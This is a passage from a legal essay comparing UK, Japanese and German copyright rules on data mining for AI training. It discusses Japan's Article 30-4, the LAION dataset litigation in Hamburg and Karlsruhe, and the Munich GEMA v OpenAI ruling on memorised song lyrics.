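AI developers argue that a wider exception would bring investment. OpenAI told the government that companies need legal certainty before they spend billions of pounds on infrastructure. Anthropic said that broader access to data would improve AI safety and reduce bias. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, argued that developers will train on British works abroad whatever the UK decides, and that the UK will miss the economic benefit.

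The government was not persuaded that the law decides where companies train models. Energy prices, computing facilities and support for start-ups also matter, and firms already based abroad may see little reason to move. But the coalition's argument shows that the present rule affects firms unevenly. A large developer can train in the United States, while a small British firm adapting an existing model to a specialist task may lack the money and legal advice to do so.

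Creators and publishers oppose any exception for commercial mining. UK Music, which represents the music industry, objects that an opt-out assumes consent instead of requiring it. The Creators' Rights Alliance says it is "impossible" for an individual to opt out a large body of work. The British Copyright Council thinks both proposed exceptions would breach the three-step test in international copyright law. Many of these opponents also argue that licensing already works, but the evidence is mixed. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39 per cent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in talks, while the Association of Independent Music said that "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent labels. The Creators' Rights Alliance expects individual creators to earn very little from such deals.

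Between these camps, universities, libraries and life-science companies want to widen only the research exception. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance would extend section 29A to cover partnerships with companies, the transfer of knowledge to industry, peer review and the checking of results. Letting reviewers see the copies would do rightholders little harm. Covering partnerships with companies is riskier, because it would weaken the condition that now keeps commercial projects out. A proposal from CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, handles this risk better. Researchers and developers could work freely until a product reaches the market, but would then need licences and have to be open about their sources, so a company could not avoid paying by having a university do the early work.

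The government is still considering an exception focused on science and research. As outlined, it could cover models used as analytical tools but not models whose output competes with the works they were trained on, such as a music generator trained on songs. It would also exclude pirated copies. The government has not settled the details, and whether the exception would allow laundering would depend on whether its limits also bound later users of the model.

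### Copying done abroad

Copyright law applies country by country, so section 29A governs only copying in the UK. Its ban on transfers covers only copies made under that section, so it does not apply to a dataset that a university in Germany or the United States assembled under local rules. A British company still needs a licence to download the works in that dataset to a computer in London. If it downloads them to servers in Virginia and trains there, American law applies. Large AI firms told the UK government that they usually train their main models outside the UK, mostly in the United States.

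UK law can still apply when a dataset or model made abroad reaches the UK. Offering the UK public a dataset that contains the works may infringe copyright, wherever the dataset was made. Importing a model can also infringe, but the High Court held in Getty Images v Stability AI that the model must contain copies of the works. That ruling is under appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing in November 2026.

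Some rightholders want any model sold in the UK to comply with UK copyright law, wherever the developer trained it. In March 2026 the government declined to propose such a rule because it feared that developers would withhold models from the UK or release them late, which would hurt the many British businesses that build on them.

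## Japanese law: one exception for research and business alike

In the UK and the EU, a company that mines protected works faces limits that a university does not. In Japan, both can usually copy the same works without permission. The exception in Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act depends on whether the person copying a work wants anyone to read, watch or listen to it, and the article mentions neither research nor commerce.

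### Use without enjoyment

Japan's *Copyright Act*, in the English translation on Japanese Law Translation, a Ministry of Justice website, lets anyone exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, or to let someone else enjoy them. The exception lists three typical cases, though other uses can qualify: testing technology for recording or otherwise using works, data analysis, and computer processing in which no human perceives the work. The exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", considering the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use.

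The scope of the exception therefore depends largely on the word "enjoy". *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* (2019), the government's basic guidance on the exception, defines enjoyment as satisfying an intellectual or emotional want by reading or watching a work. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright and issued the guidance, reasons that copyright lets owners charge people who have such wants. A computer has none, so an owner whose novel becomes training data has not lost a paying reader.

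The agency considers the circumstances as well as the stated purpose. A camera maker may copy paintings to test whether a new camera reproduces colours correctly, but a shop may not play a film all day to let customers compare televisions, because they will also watch the film.

Tatsuhiro Ueno, in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, considers the Japanese exception more robust than those of other countries. It does not restrict who may mine or why, owners cannot opt out, and miners do not need lawful access to the work. Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, has long promoted Japan as a "Paradise for Machine learning", but his description matches the text of the provision.

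Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* describes a debate, known as the "override problem", about whether terms of use can forbid what copyright law allows. A company that scrapes a news site against its terms might not infringe copyright but could still face a claim for breach of contract.

### Datasets that may change hands

Japan has allowed data mining since a 2009 amendment created what Ueno calls the first such exception in the world. That exception, Article 47-7, already covered companies. A comparison of the old and new provisions by SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center, shows that it limited what miners could do with the works. The 2018 amendment, in force since 1 January 2019, replaced Article 47-7 with Article 30-4.

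| | Article 47-7 (2009) | Article 30-4 (since 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted acts | Recording on a storage medium; adaptation | Any kind of use |
| Type of analysis | Statistical, by computer | Any, with or without a computer |
| Passing copies to other miners | Not included | Included |
| Main exclusion | Databases made for people who analyse data | Uses that unreasonably prejudice the owner |

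Legislators deleted the word "statistical" from the definition of analysis so that it would clearly cover deep learning, the method behind current AI models. The English translation still contains "statistical", which makes the exception look narrower than it is.

Miners may now pass copies on, which is the important change for data laundering. The Agency for Cultural Affairs states that Article 30-4 covers giving collected training data to third parties who develop AI, provided the data is used only for that purpose. SOFTIC's examples go further and include reselling a dataset to another analyst once the seller has finished with it. A university in Osaka could therefore collect two million captioned drawings and sell them to a game studio that wants to train an image generator. The exception would not cover the studio's artists looking through the drawings for inspiration.

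An open download page is harder to justify, because visitors to a page that offers whole novels can download them to read. A notice asking them not to may not be enough, since the agency also considers the circumstances when it judges purpose. Even so, Japan's rule is far looser than those in Germany and the UK, where researchers may not hand their copies to a company for commercial training without the copyright owner's consent.

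A separate provision, Article 47-5, lets services that search for information, or analyse data and provide the results, show people extracts from works. A plagiarism checker, for example, may display the sentences in older articles that match a student's essay. The extract must be minor and incidental to the result, but the operator may copy whole works to prepare the service, and one firm may build the database for another. Operators must take steps against data leaks, and internet search services must respect technical blocks on crawlers. Article 47-5 also has a clause, absent from Article 30-4, that denies protection to an operator who knows that the work was published illegally.

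### The 2024 guidance

When generative AI spread in 2023, the government asked how far Article 30-4 reached. A legal subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises the agency, met seven times and received 24,938 public comments, 73 of them from organisations. It published its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" on 15 March 2024. According to SOFTIC (2024), the agency said the document refined how to read the existing law. It therefore changed no rule, and courts may disagree with it. It has still remained influential, and The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide by lawyers, listed it among three key documents for AI in Japan.

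In the subcommittee's view, Article 30-4 does not apply if any purpose of the use is enjoyment. Its main example is a developer who trains an existing model further to reproduce creative expression from the training data. Training on a few works by one illustrator is harder to judge, because copyright does not protect a style, but the drawings may share more than a style, such as a distinctive character. A developer who copies them so that the model will output that character has an enjoyment purpose.

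Outsiders rarely know what a developer intended. The subcommittee said that an occasional output resembling a training work is little evidence of an enjoyment purpose, but that "remarkably frequent" ones may suggest one. Ueno had the word "remarkably" added, fearing that developers would otherwise think they had to prevent every frequent resemblance.

Some lawyers reject the idea of mixed purposes. Matsushita (松下, 2025), in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について*, a journal article on Article 30-4 and machine learning, argues that no human perceives the works during training, so nobody can be enjoying them. On this view, owners should sue over infringing outputs instead. The subcommittee's reading fits the Act better, because Article 30-4 rules out a purpose of letting *others* enjoy the work, and a developer can have that purpose even if no human perceives the work during training. That reading also gives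 a clear role to Article 47-5, which permits small extracts in the output.

The least controversial use of the proviso concerns databases sold for data analysis. Copying one without paying deprives the owner of the sale it was made for. The subcommittee added that the database can be an online service. For example, a newspaper might let people read its articles on its website and sell the same articles, organised for mining, through an API. A company that scrapes the website instead of paying may fall under the proviso if it copies enough to reproduce the database's creative selection or arrangement.

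**Blocks on crawlers.** An owner's objection has no effect by itself, but a technical block can matter indirectly. If a publisher blocks AI crawlers and has sold data for analysis before, the subcommittee thinks one may infer that it plans to sell a database containing the site's material. Evading the block to collect that material in bulk could then damage the database's future market and trigger the proviso. The subcommittee gave *The New York Times* as an example of a publisher that blocks crawlers and offers a mining licence. Some members doubted that evading a block would always damage the market, or that the proviso should apply even if it did.

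The proviso protects far fewer people than the EU opt-out. Ueno stresses that it applies only in relation to the database, so a company that breaks it infringes the newspaper's copyright in the database but not the copyright in each article. A freelance journalist whose article is on the site has no claim on this ground. An illustrator who blocks crawlers from a personal website but has no database to sell gets no legal protection from the block.

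According to Ueno, the Agency for Cultural Affairs told rightholders in its July 2024 checklist, *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス*, that they could legally prevent unauthorised training on their works by selling collections of them as training datasets. Ueno objects that owners who do this still cannot use copyright in the works themselves to prohibit mining.

The passage on crawlers drew criticism while still a draft. *「AIと著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に対する意見 (2024)*, a comment published by Meiji University, objected that the draft went too deeply into hypothetical cases like this one, which courts should decide on the facts of a real dispute. The objection is reasonable, because inferring a future database from a crawler block takes several steps, none of which appears in the statute.

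**Pirate sites.** The subcommittee said that developers should strictly refrain from collecting data from websites they know to host pirated copies. It did not say that doing so makes the copying for training unlawful, but it did say that a developer who knowingly used a pirate site is more likely to be liable if the model produces infringing output. According to one opinion in a footnote, knowledge of piracy is also a factor in applying the proviso.

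The subcommittee was cautious because a crawler cannot easily distinguish pirated copies from lawful ones, and unlawful copies range from whole comics to social media posts that quote too much. This does not explain why the law should be lenient with a developer who knows a copy is unlawful. The Act's private copying rule generally makes it infringement to knowingly download a pirated film to watch at home, but Article 30-4 has no equivalent rule for a company that knowingly downloads the same film to train a model.

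### What creators wanted and what the government offered

Part of the anger among creators came from a false report. According to *Japan's Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training* (Stephens, 2024), news outlets wrongly claimed that a minister had said Japan would not enforce copyright on training data. AI advocates abroad cited this supposed policy as an example to follow.

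Creators also made complaints that did not rest on a misunderstanding. They told the government that developers trained on their works without permission and on pirated copies, and they feared that models would flood the market with pictures in their style and take work away from them. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association put its case to a government panel in November 2023, in the same session as Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第３回）* (2023).

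The subcommittee accepted that AI could replace demand for a particular artist, but concluded that the proviso does not cover this harm if the output shares only ideas or style with the artist's works. Unusually, the main text of the guidance records that "a certain number" of opinions disagreed. The dissenters argued that the proviso protects "the interests of the copyright owner", which need not be limited to losses from infringement.

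Ueno defends the majority with a comparison to software. Under Article 30-4, programmers may take apart a rival's program to learn how it works, and may then write a competing one that uses the same unprotected methods. It would be strange if the proviso forbade the analysis because the rival might lose sales. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary competition but less so for a model trained on one living artist, which can produce thousands of substitutes a day. The proviso's open wording leaves a court free to weigh that difference.

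The government has answered creators mostly by explaining the law. It has told them that they can bring claims over infringing output, use technical blocks and sell datasets, and that general tort law may apply where AI output unlawfully harms someone's business. It has given them neither a right to refuse training nor payment for it. The debate has continued. The Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第８回）* (2025) records that the panel on AI and intellectual property met in October 2025, for the first time since its 2024 interim report, with a new list of possible issues and that year's intellectual property plan on the agenda.

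### What is left of the laundering charge

In Japan, a company hardly ever needs a university to obtain works that it could not lawfully copy itself. In the earlier example of a list of 1,000 pictures, 150 of which carry an opt-out, the company may copy all 1,000. Getting them from a university would save it time and money but would not avoid any legal restriction. The photographers who opted out are worse off than in Europe, because the company can copy their pictures directly.

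The charge is still partly valid when a work is behind a paywall. A university that subscribes to a medical journal can copy the articles for analysis and, on the agency's reading, give them to a drug company that trains a model. The drug company has never paid for access and could not have obtained the articles on its own. The subscription contract may forbid the transfer, and the proviso probably does too if the publisher sells its articles in a form made for mining. If the publisher sells no such product, it may have no copyright claim against the drug company.

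The proviso rarely treats universities and companies differently, because it limits both. If a university copies a database sold for data mining without a licence and passes it to a company, the university's copying is already an infringement. Because the proviso refers to the circumstances of each use, a court could find that a laboratory's single experiment did the owner no unreasonable harm but that a company's large-scale training did. The subcommittee drew no such distinction between users.

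A company can also avoid an opt-out by choosing where to train. If it downloads a Japanese dataset to servers in Frankfurt, it makes new copies under German law and must leave out the 150 reserved pictures. If it trains in Tokyo instead, it can use all 1,000 and bring only the weights to Germany. As long as the weights contain no protected expression, the company has copied nothing in Germany. Stricter rules for research bodies would not stop this, because the company doesn't need a university or nonprofit to do it.

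## The LAION case in the German courts

German law gives research bodies more freedom than companies to copy works. In Japan, both have much the same freedom, so a company rarely needs a university to copy works for it. The main test of the German distinction so far is a lawsuit by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, against LAION, the nonprofit behind the best-known link datasets, for downloading one of his pictures while building its LAION-5B dataset. Two Hamburg courts ruled for LAION, partly for different reasons, and Kneschke has taken the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) describes the first ruling as the first public German decision on mining for machine learning, and probably the first in Europe.

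### One download

Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in one of LAION's datasets and asked LAION to remove them, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). LAION replied that it held no copies, only a database of links. The dataset did consist of links, but LAION had to copy the pictures to make it.

According to the Hamburg Regional Court's judgment of 27 September 2024 (LG Hamburg, 2024), in the second half of 2021 LAION downloaded pictures listed in an existing American collection, used software to check them against their captions, and published 5.85 billion pairs of links and captions for those that matched. It downloaded Kneschke's photograph as a free, watermarked preview from the website of a stock photo agency that sold licences for it. Since at least 13 January 2021, the agency's terms had forbidden visitors to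 use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site, giving scraping as an example.

Kneschke asked for an injunction to stop LAION from copying the photograph to create AI training datasets. He had also asked to what extent LAION had used it, but both sides declared that request settled at the hearing on 11 July 2024. His claim did not concern the publication of the link or any company that had trained a model.

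After looking at the raw files on Kneschke's laptop, the judges accepted that he had taken the photograph. They also held that LAION had infringed his rights by copying the watermarked version without his consent, unless an exception applied.

LAION first relied on the exception for temporary technical copies, which is open to any company and has no opt-out. It said that its software had deleted each picture immediately after the analysis. The court rejected this defence because LAION had not said how long it kept the pictures, had itself programmed the deletion, and had deliberately downloaded the files to analyse them. The second reason is weak, since all automatic deletion has to be programmed by somebody. But a copy counts as transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs, and the court could not judge that without knowing how long LAION kept the pictures.

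### Why building a dataset counted as research

LAION won under section 60d of the German Copyright Act, the research exemption. The court defined scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. Under this definition, research does not have to succeed, and it includes preparatory work such as collecting data for later analysis. Making the dataset might not produce knowledge in itself, but the court called it a basic step towards doing so.

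Kneschke objected that LAION's statutes mention only the "promotion" of research, and that a collection handed to companies was not research. LAION pointed to its paper on the dataset, which other academic works had cited 1,403 times by April 2024. The court relied instead on LAION's free publication of the dataset, which made it available to people who study neural networks and was enough to show that it served later research. The judges therefore did not decide the disputed question of whether LAION also develops its own models. As Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* points out, on this reasoning a body that builds a dataset can qualify for the exemption even if only other people train on it.

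Treating data collection as research is sensible. An astronomer who catalogues stars for colleagues to study is doing science, even if the colleagues make all the discoveries. Inferring a research purpose from free publication is less convincing, because almost any large collection of pictures is useful to some AI researcher. By that reasoning, a nonprofit could make nearly any scraping project count as research by posting the result online.

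The court gave two reasons why commercial use of the dataset did not matter. First, it said that companies also do research, even though the exemption does not cover them, so their use of the dataset did not undermine its research purpose. This does not quite answer Kneschke's complaint that companies had used the dataset to build products. The second reason is better. The exemption depends on LAION's purposes, not those of its users, and LAION gave the dataset away. Nobody had shown that LAION was preparing a commercial product of its own.

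To decide whether LAION's purposes were non-commercial, the judges looked only at the activity in question and ignored how LAION was organised and funded, an approach they took from a recital of the EU's 2001 copyright directive. But the criterion in section 60d is whether the *institution* pursues non-commercial purposes, and the 2019 directive also defines research organisations by their goals and structure. A body that earns most of its income from consulting for AI companies would pass the court's test for any dataset it gave away, but might well fail a test of the whole institution. The choice of test probably made no difference to LAION, since Kneschke did not show that it sold anything.

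### Ties to AI companies

A research organisation loses the exemption if a company it works with has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The court held that the wording of the provision requires the person suing to prove this.

Kneschke's main allegation concerned LAION's ties to a company that the published judgment does not name. Wolters Kluwer identifies it as Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. One of LAION's co-founders worked there as head of machine learning operations, and another member was a research scientist there. Kneschke added that the company's founder had said in an interview that the company had financed the dataset. LAION replied that the company had provided computing resources in the start-up phase but no money, and had received no preferential access.

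The court held that two members' jobs did not prove that the company controlled LAION's research. Kneschke had alleged that the company trained its service on the dataset, but not that it had preferential access. Rosati's objection that the court gave these jobs no weight is a little overstated, because the judges considered them and found them insufficient.

Kneschke also submitted a chat from 28 September 2021. In his account, a LAION co-founder urged colleagues to hurry because someone had contributed 5,000 dollars, and wanted to give that person the data even if LAION could not yet publish it. Kneschke said the donor worked for a commercial AI provider. The court did not decide whether the chat meant what he claimed, or whether an offer of early access would count as preferential access, because nobody had shown that the donor's company had decisive influence over LAION.

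Kneschke had some evidence that one company had influence over LAION and that another might have received early access to its data, but the exclusion applies only if the same company has both. This reading of the statute is correct, and it means that a research body can fill its posts with one company's employees and give a second company early access to its data without losing the exemption.

The burden of proof weakens the exclusion further, because contracts, donations and early downloads are recorded in files that a photographer cannot see. German civil procedure partly remedies this through the secondary burden of pleading, which requires a party who knows the facts to give details even if the other side carries the burden of proof. Unlike Kneschke, LAION could say whether anyone had received the data early. A court could reasonably require a research body to answer such a question once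 a claimant has produced a concrete sign like the chat.

### Competition from AI pictures

Kneschke also argued that LAION's copying failed the three-step test because mass copying for generative AI lets machines replace the authors whose works they were trained on. He further argued that such copying was not data mining.

The court separated three acts: making a dataset, training a model on it, and generating new pictures with the model. The case concerned only the first. The court accepted that LAION might already have had the third in mind, but when LAION made the dataset, nobody could know whether training would succeed or what a model would produce. The judges thought such a general intention was too uncertain a basis for deciding whether making the dataset was lawful. They added that someone can always use the results of mining to train a model that competes with authors, so if that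 possibility were enough to make mining unlawful, the law would have to forbid it altogether.

The second argument is stronger. People who built a dataset of captioned pictures in 2021 could certainly foresee image generators, though not particular images. The court acknowledged this and relied more on legal certainty than on the collectors' ignorance. Its approach fits copyright law, which judges each act of copying separately. It also explains why critics who speak of data laundering find the result unsatisfying. A court that looks only at the collector will find a modest internal copy and little harm, because the harm these critics complain of comes later, from someone else.

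In deciding whether LAION was mining, the judges readily found that software comparing a picture with its caption looks for a correlation, which is one of the statute's examples of what mining seeks. They doubted the theory that mining may use only information "hidden" in data and not a work's creative content, because they could not see clearly how the two differ in a digital work. Kneschke had submitted the study by Dornis and Stober, who argue that generative training is not mining, but the court noted that even they thought the exception probably covered making datasets before training.

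### Is a ban in ordinary language machine-readable?

An opt-out has no effect on the research exemption, so the regional court did not need to decide whether the agency's ban on bots was valid. It discussed the question anyway because LAION had also relied on the general mining exception, section 44b. Under that section, an opt-out for works online is valid only if it is machine-readable.

At the hearing, LAION argued that an opt-out needs a standard format such as robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should avoid on a website. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Machine readable or not?*, Kneschke's side replied that digital plain text is readable enough and that most authors lack the technical knowledge to use such formats. Kneschke himself had written in a February 2023 email that he had neither the skills nor the money to declare an opt-out, and LAION used the email to argue that he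 had not made one.

The judges leaned towards Kneschke, against what they described as the prevailing view among German scholars. They read "machine-readable" as "machine-understandable", so an opt-out written in ordinary language could qualify once software could understand it. They thought the EU's AI Act supported this reading because it requires providers of general-purpose models to identify opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology, which includes software that understands language. They also thought it inconsistent to let companies copy works to build models that understand text without expecting them to use such models to read an opt-out.

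They rejected two objections from the literature:

- **Circularity.** A miner who uses AI to look for opt-outs is already mining, before knowing whether mining is allowed. The court replied that copyright restricts copying, not analysis, and that a crawler can check a page with fleeting copies that the exception for temporary copies covers.
- **Other EU law.** The Open Data Directive uses "machine-readable" for formats that software can process easily. The court replied that this directive serves only people who want data, while the opt-out rule has to balance miners against rightholders.

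These answers are persuasive but incomplete, because the court still had to decide what software could do in 2021, and Kneschke had pointed only to tools available in 2023. The judges suspected that LAION already had suitable technology, because its own software compared captions with pictures. That inference is doubtful, since a program that scores how well "dog on a beach" fits a picture cannot necessarily recognise a ban in a website's terms. The ban was also on the agency's terms page, which a program does not need to open to fetch image files from a list of addresses.

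If the regional court was right about the opt-out, this photograph is a clear example of a work that somebody could launder, because LAION could copy it only as a research organisation and no company could have copied it under section 44b.

### The appeal ruling of December 2025

On 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It went further than the first court, finding that LAION could rely on both the general data mining exception and the research exception, according to its press release (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025).

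The appeal judges agreed that LAION had been mining, as the general exception defines it. According to the law firm CMS's account of the judgment, *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, they reasoned that the match between a picture and its caption is a correlation, or at least some other kind of information. Checking for that match was therefore mining in itself, whether or not later training would be.

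The court accepted most of Kneschke's case on the opt-out. He could rely on the agency's ban, because a photographer who sells through an agency agrees to sell on its terms. The ban did not have to mention data mining, since it covered all automated access. The opt-out failed only because it was not machine-readable. In the court's view, an opt-out is machine-readable only if software can interpret its text, not just capture it, and so leave the works it covers out of the analysis. Software could capture the agency's sentence, which was in the site's source code as well as in its terms. But Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret it in the second half of 2021, and the court noted that generative AI systems with that ability only came out at the end of 2022.

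The burden of proof decided this point. The miner has to prove that there was no valid opt-out, but the rightholder must first explain what the opt-out looked like and, where necessary, why a machine could read it. It is fair to ask rightholders to describe their own website, but harder to justify asking a photographer what text-analysis software could do three years before the trial, even though the defendant is the one that builds AI datasets. The court's reference to generative AI is also questionable. Someone could have written a simple search for words such as "bots" and "scraping" well before 2022, though it would also have flagged pages that merely mention them. The court's test leaves unclear whether such a crude filter "interprets" a ban.

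Both Hamburg courts judge machine-readability by the technology available when the miner makes the copy, but they differ on what was available in 2021. The appeal ruling therefore offers little protection to a company that uses LAION's list to download the same picture in 2026, when software that can understand a written restriction on bots is widely available. The company would be making a new copy, and under the court's reasoning the same restriction might now be a valid opt-out.

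The ruling also changes what the case implies about laundering. If the opt-out was invalid in 2021, any company could have made the same download under the general exception, so LAION's research status gave nobody extra access. On the regional court's view, that status did give extra access. The answer for this photograph therefore depends on whether software in 2021 could read the opt-out, and it may differ for other pictures in the dataset whose owners used robots.txt.

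The appeal judges also agreed that making the dataset was research for the purposes of the exemption. They classed it as applied research, describing it as a methodical and verifiable process aimed at later knowledge. Verifiability is a useful addition to the regional court's definition because it requires the collector to show its method, not merely post the result. According to Hogan Lovells' case tracker *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the court counted both creating and publishing the dataset as research.

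Commercial use did not change the outcome, since no company had decisive influence over LAION. An English version of the Federal Court's announcement of the case, in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), gives a further reason, that anyone who releases work openly makes it available to everybody, including commercial providers. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, had earlier called the use of the research exemption in this case controversial. The appeal court's point fits the wording of section 60d, which does not make the exemption depend on who reads the results.

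According to CMS, the court applied the three-step test and found that the copying was purely internal and did not interfere with the normal exploitation of the photograph. In weighing both sides' interests, it counted the organisation's non-commercial status in LAION's favour and noted that a valid opt-out could have prevented the use. That last argument works only for the general exception, because research organisations may ignore opt-outs under section 60d. Even a valid opt-out would not have stopped LAION from relying on that section.

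Kneschke is not entitled to payment either. According to heise's *AI Training*, the court explained that legislators had decided not to require payment for uses under the exception. The court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were of fundamental importance.

### The hearing in Karlsruhe

The Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe heard the case (I ZR 281/25) on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that LAION's download was a reproduction in the legal sense. The open question was whether an exception justified it. Koch also stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, and that it did not matter whether anyone had later trained a model on it.

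Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not been mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a "model example" of mining, because it produced information about whether the picture matched the caption.

The German statute supports LAION on this point, since it defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works. The directive does not set a minimum quantity either. If mining did require the analysis of many works together, as Kneschke argues, LAION's caption check might fall outside the exceptions, but training a model on billions of pictures would fit the definition fairly well. A win for Kneschke on that ground could therefore make it easier for companies to defend the training that photographers fear most.

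Koch explained that German copyright law in this area rests on a European directive, and that the court must refer open questions about it to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026), a report for the news service MLex, described the German court as "poised" to do so. The questions would concern data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exemption. The answers would bind courts in every member state and would come while the European Commission is considering whether to revise the rules. The Federal Court would still have to apply the answers to Kneschke's photograph, so a final judgment could be a long way off.

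The court did not decide the case on the day of the hearing. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), a news article of 23 November, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. It is the only source for that date so far, as the AFP report had said only that the court would set a date later. The court may well refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union instead of giving a judgment.

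### Releasing the dataset and training on it

Kneschke challenged one download, so the courts have not had to decide whether LAION may distribute the dataset. That question is minor for a list of links, apart from any captions that copyright protects, and Kneschke did not sue over a caption.

The rulings offer much less protection to someone who publishes the actual pictures. The appeal court treated publication as part of LAION's research, but neither section 44b nor section 60d permits distributing the copies to the public. CMS expects that a court might decide differently if a dataset permanently stored the works, or if the use were purely commercial. The court described the copying as internal, which would not fit a dataset of copies that anyone can download.

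The parties disagreed about whether LAION had deleted Kneschke's picture after checking it. The regional court did not settle this, and the question remains open. Only the research exemption would have let LAION keep the picture once the mining was done, so a company that followed LAION's example but kept its files could not safely rely on the appeal ruling.

The courts in this case also have not decided whether a company may train a model on the pictures behind the links. The regional court expressly left open whether section 44b covers AI training as a whole, although its doubts about the narrow reading of mining suggest some sympathy for developers. The appeal court called the question irrelevant to the caption check. A Munich court had already faced the question in a case about song lyrics and OpenAI's language models. According to an editor's headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian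 state's legal database, that court held that section 44b covers copies made in creating training material but not those made in training the model. DFN (2026), the legal bulletin of Germany's research network, told universities in May that recent case law had left the lawfulness of training on protected works unclear.

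## Court rulings on companies that train models

The Hamburg courts ruled on what LAION did, not on the companies that used its list. Courts in Munich, London and the United States have judged companies that train models or offer them to the public. Their rulings are relevant to the laundering charge because they show whether a company's liability depended on who first collected the works. None of these courts excused a company because someone else had done the collecting, and in the American cases a pirated source could count against the company.

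### Song lyrics inside a language model

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against two companies in the OpenAI group in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on these lyrics.

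GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT, without web search, for the words of each song, then for the refrain and the verses. The chatbot returned altered but recognisable versions. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these answers. To show how a user can provoke such answers, it submitted a thirteen-part riddle whose solutions together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's questions were nothing like it. They also found the lyrics too long and complex for the resemblance to be a coincidence.

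The court then had to decide whether a model that can do this contains a copy. German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work through it, directly or with a device. OpenAI argued that nobody could point to data in the model that embodied a particular song, because the model held only parameters reflecting patterns learned from the whole dataset. The court considered this irrelevant. An MP3 file discards much of a recording and is still a copy, and some picture files scatter their information in a similar way. It was enough that the model could generate likely sequences of words that recognisably reproduced the lyrics.

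Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, reports that most German and international scholars hold this view, with Leistner and Antoine in the minority. Frosio (2025), in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, argues that the court misunderstood how machine learning works and wrongly classed memorisation as reproduction. The comparison with MP3 files is imperfect, since an MP3 encoder is built to preserve a recording, while a language model retains a song by accident. But a copy can infringe copyright even if nobody meant to make it.

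Frosio is more convincing on who should be liable. The essay's second part, *Copyright in Formaldehyde* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, proposes that providers should have a duty to take reasonable precautions, such as using filters and removing duplicates from training data, while a user who deliberately extracts a song should bear the main responsibility. This is sensible for a chatbot's answers but less helpful when one organisation gives a model to another, because the memorised song is transferred with the weights whether or not anyone ever asks for it.

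### What the general mining exception covers

Like the Hamburg Regional Court, the Munich judges treated preparing the material, training the model and using the model as separate steps. They held that the general mining exception applies to AI training in principle. The editor's headnote makes it sound as though they excluded training altogether, but their reasoning is narrower. In their view, using software to extract grammar, common terms or connections between meanings is mining, even if the results end up in the model's parameters.

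The judges held that the exception does not cover a whole text that remains in the model. It permits copies made for the purpose of mining, and a song stored in a finished model serves no further analysis. OpenAI made this easier to decide by saying in its defence that it had never designed its models to reproduce training data. The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. Legislators had let data miners copy without paying because analysis alone does not affect the owner's market, whereas a stored copy does. An extension would also have made songwriters bear a risk that comes entirely from the model's operator.

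Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) describes the judgment as confirming that the exceptions allow AI training as long as it does not lead to memorisation. That is accurate, but the condition is demanding. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works. OpenAI had told the court that it could not entirely stop its models from producing training data, and that nobody yet knew how to make a model unlearn a particular text. If OpenAI was right on both points, the exception covers little of the training of large language models. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling undermines the purpose of the mining exceptions, and the court's statement about current technology is the best support for that argument.

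GEMA won an injunction, a declaration that OpenAI owes damages, and an order to disclose the revenue from the infringements. The judgment is not final (MediaLaws, *GEMA v OpenAI*), and an appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

### OpenAI's claim to be a research organisation

OpenAI also relied on section 60d, the German research exemption. It argued that its parent had always been a nonprofit and carried out scientific research. Because the statute's test applies to the institution as a whole, OpenAI said, the commercial aims of its subsidiaries did not matter and the whole group qualified, including the two companies GEMA had sued. GEMA replied that a firm that does research to develop and sell products pursues a commercial purpose.

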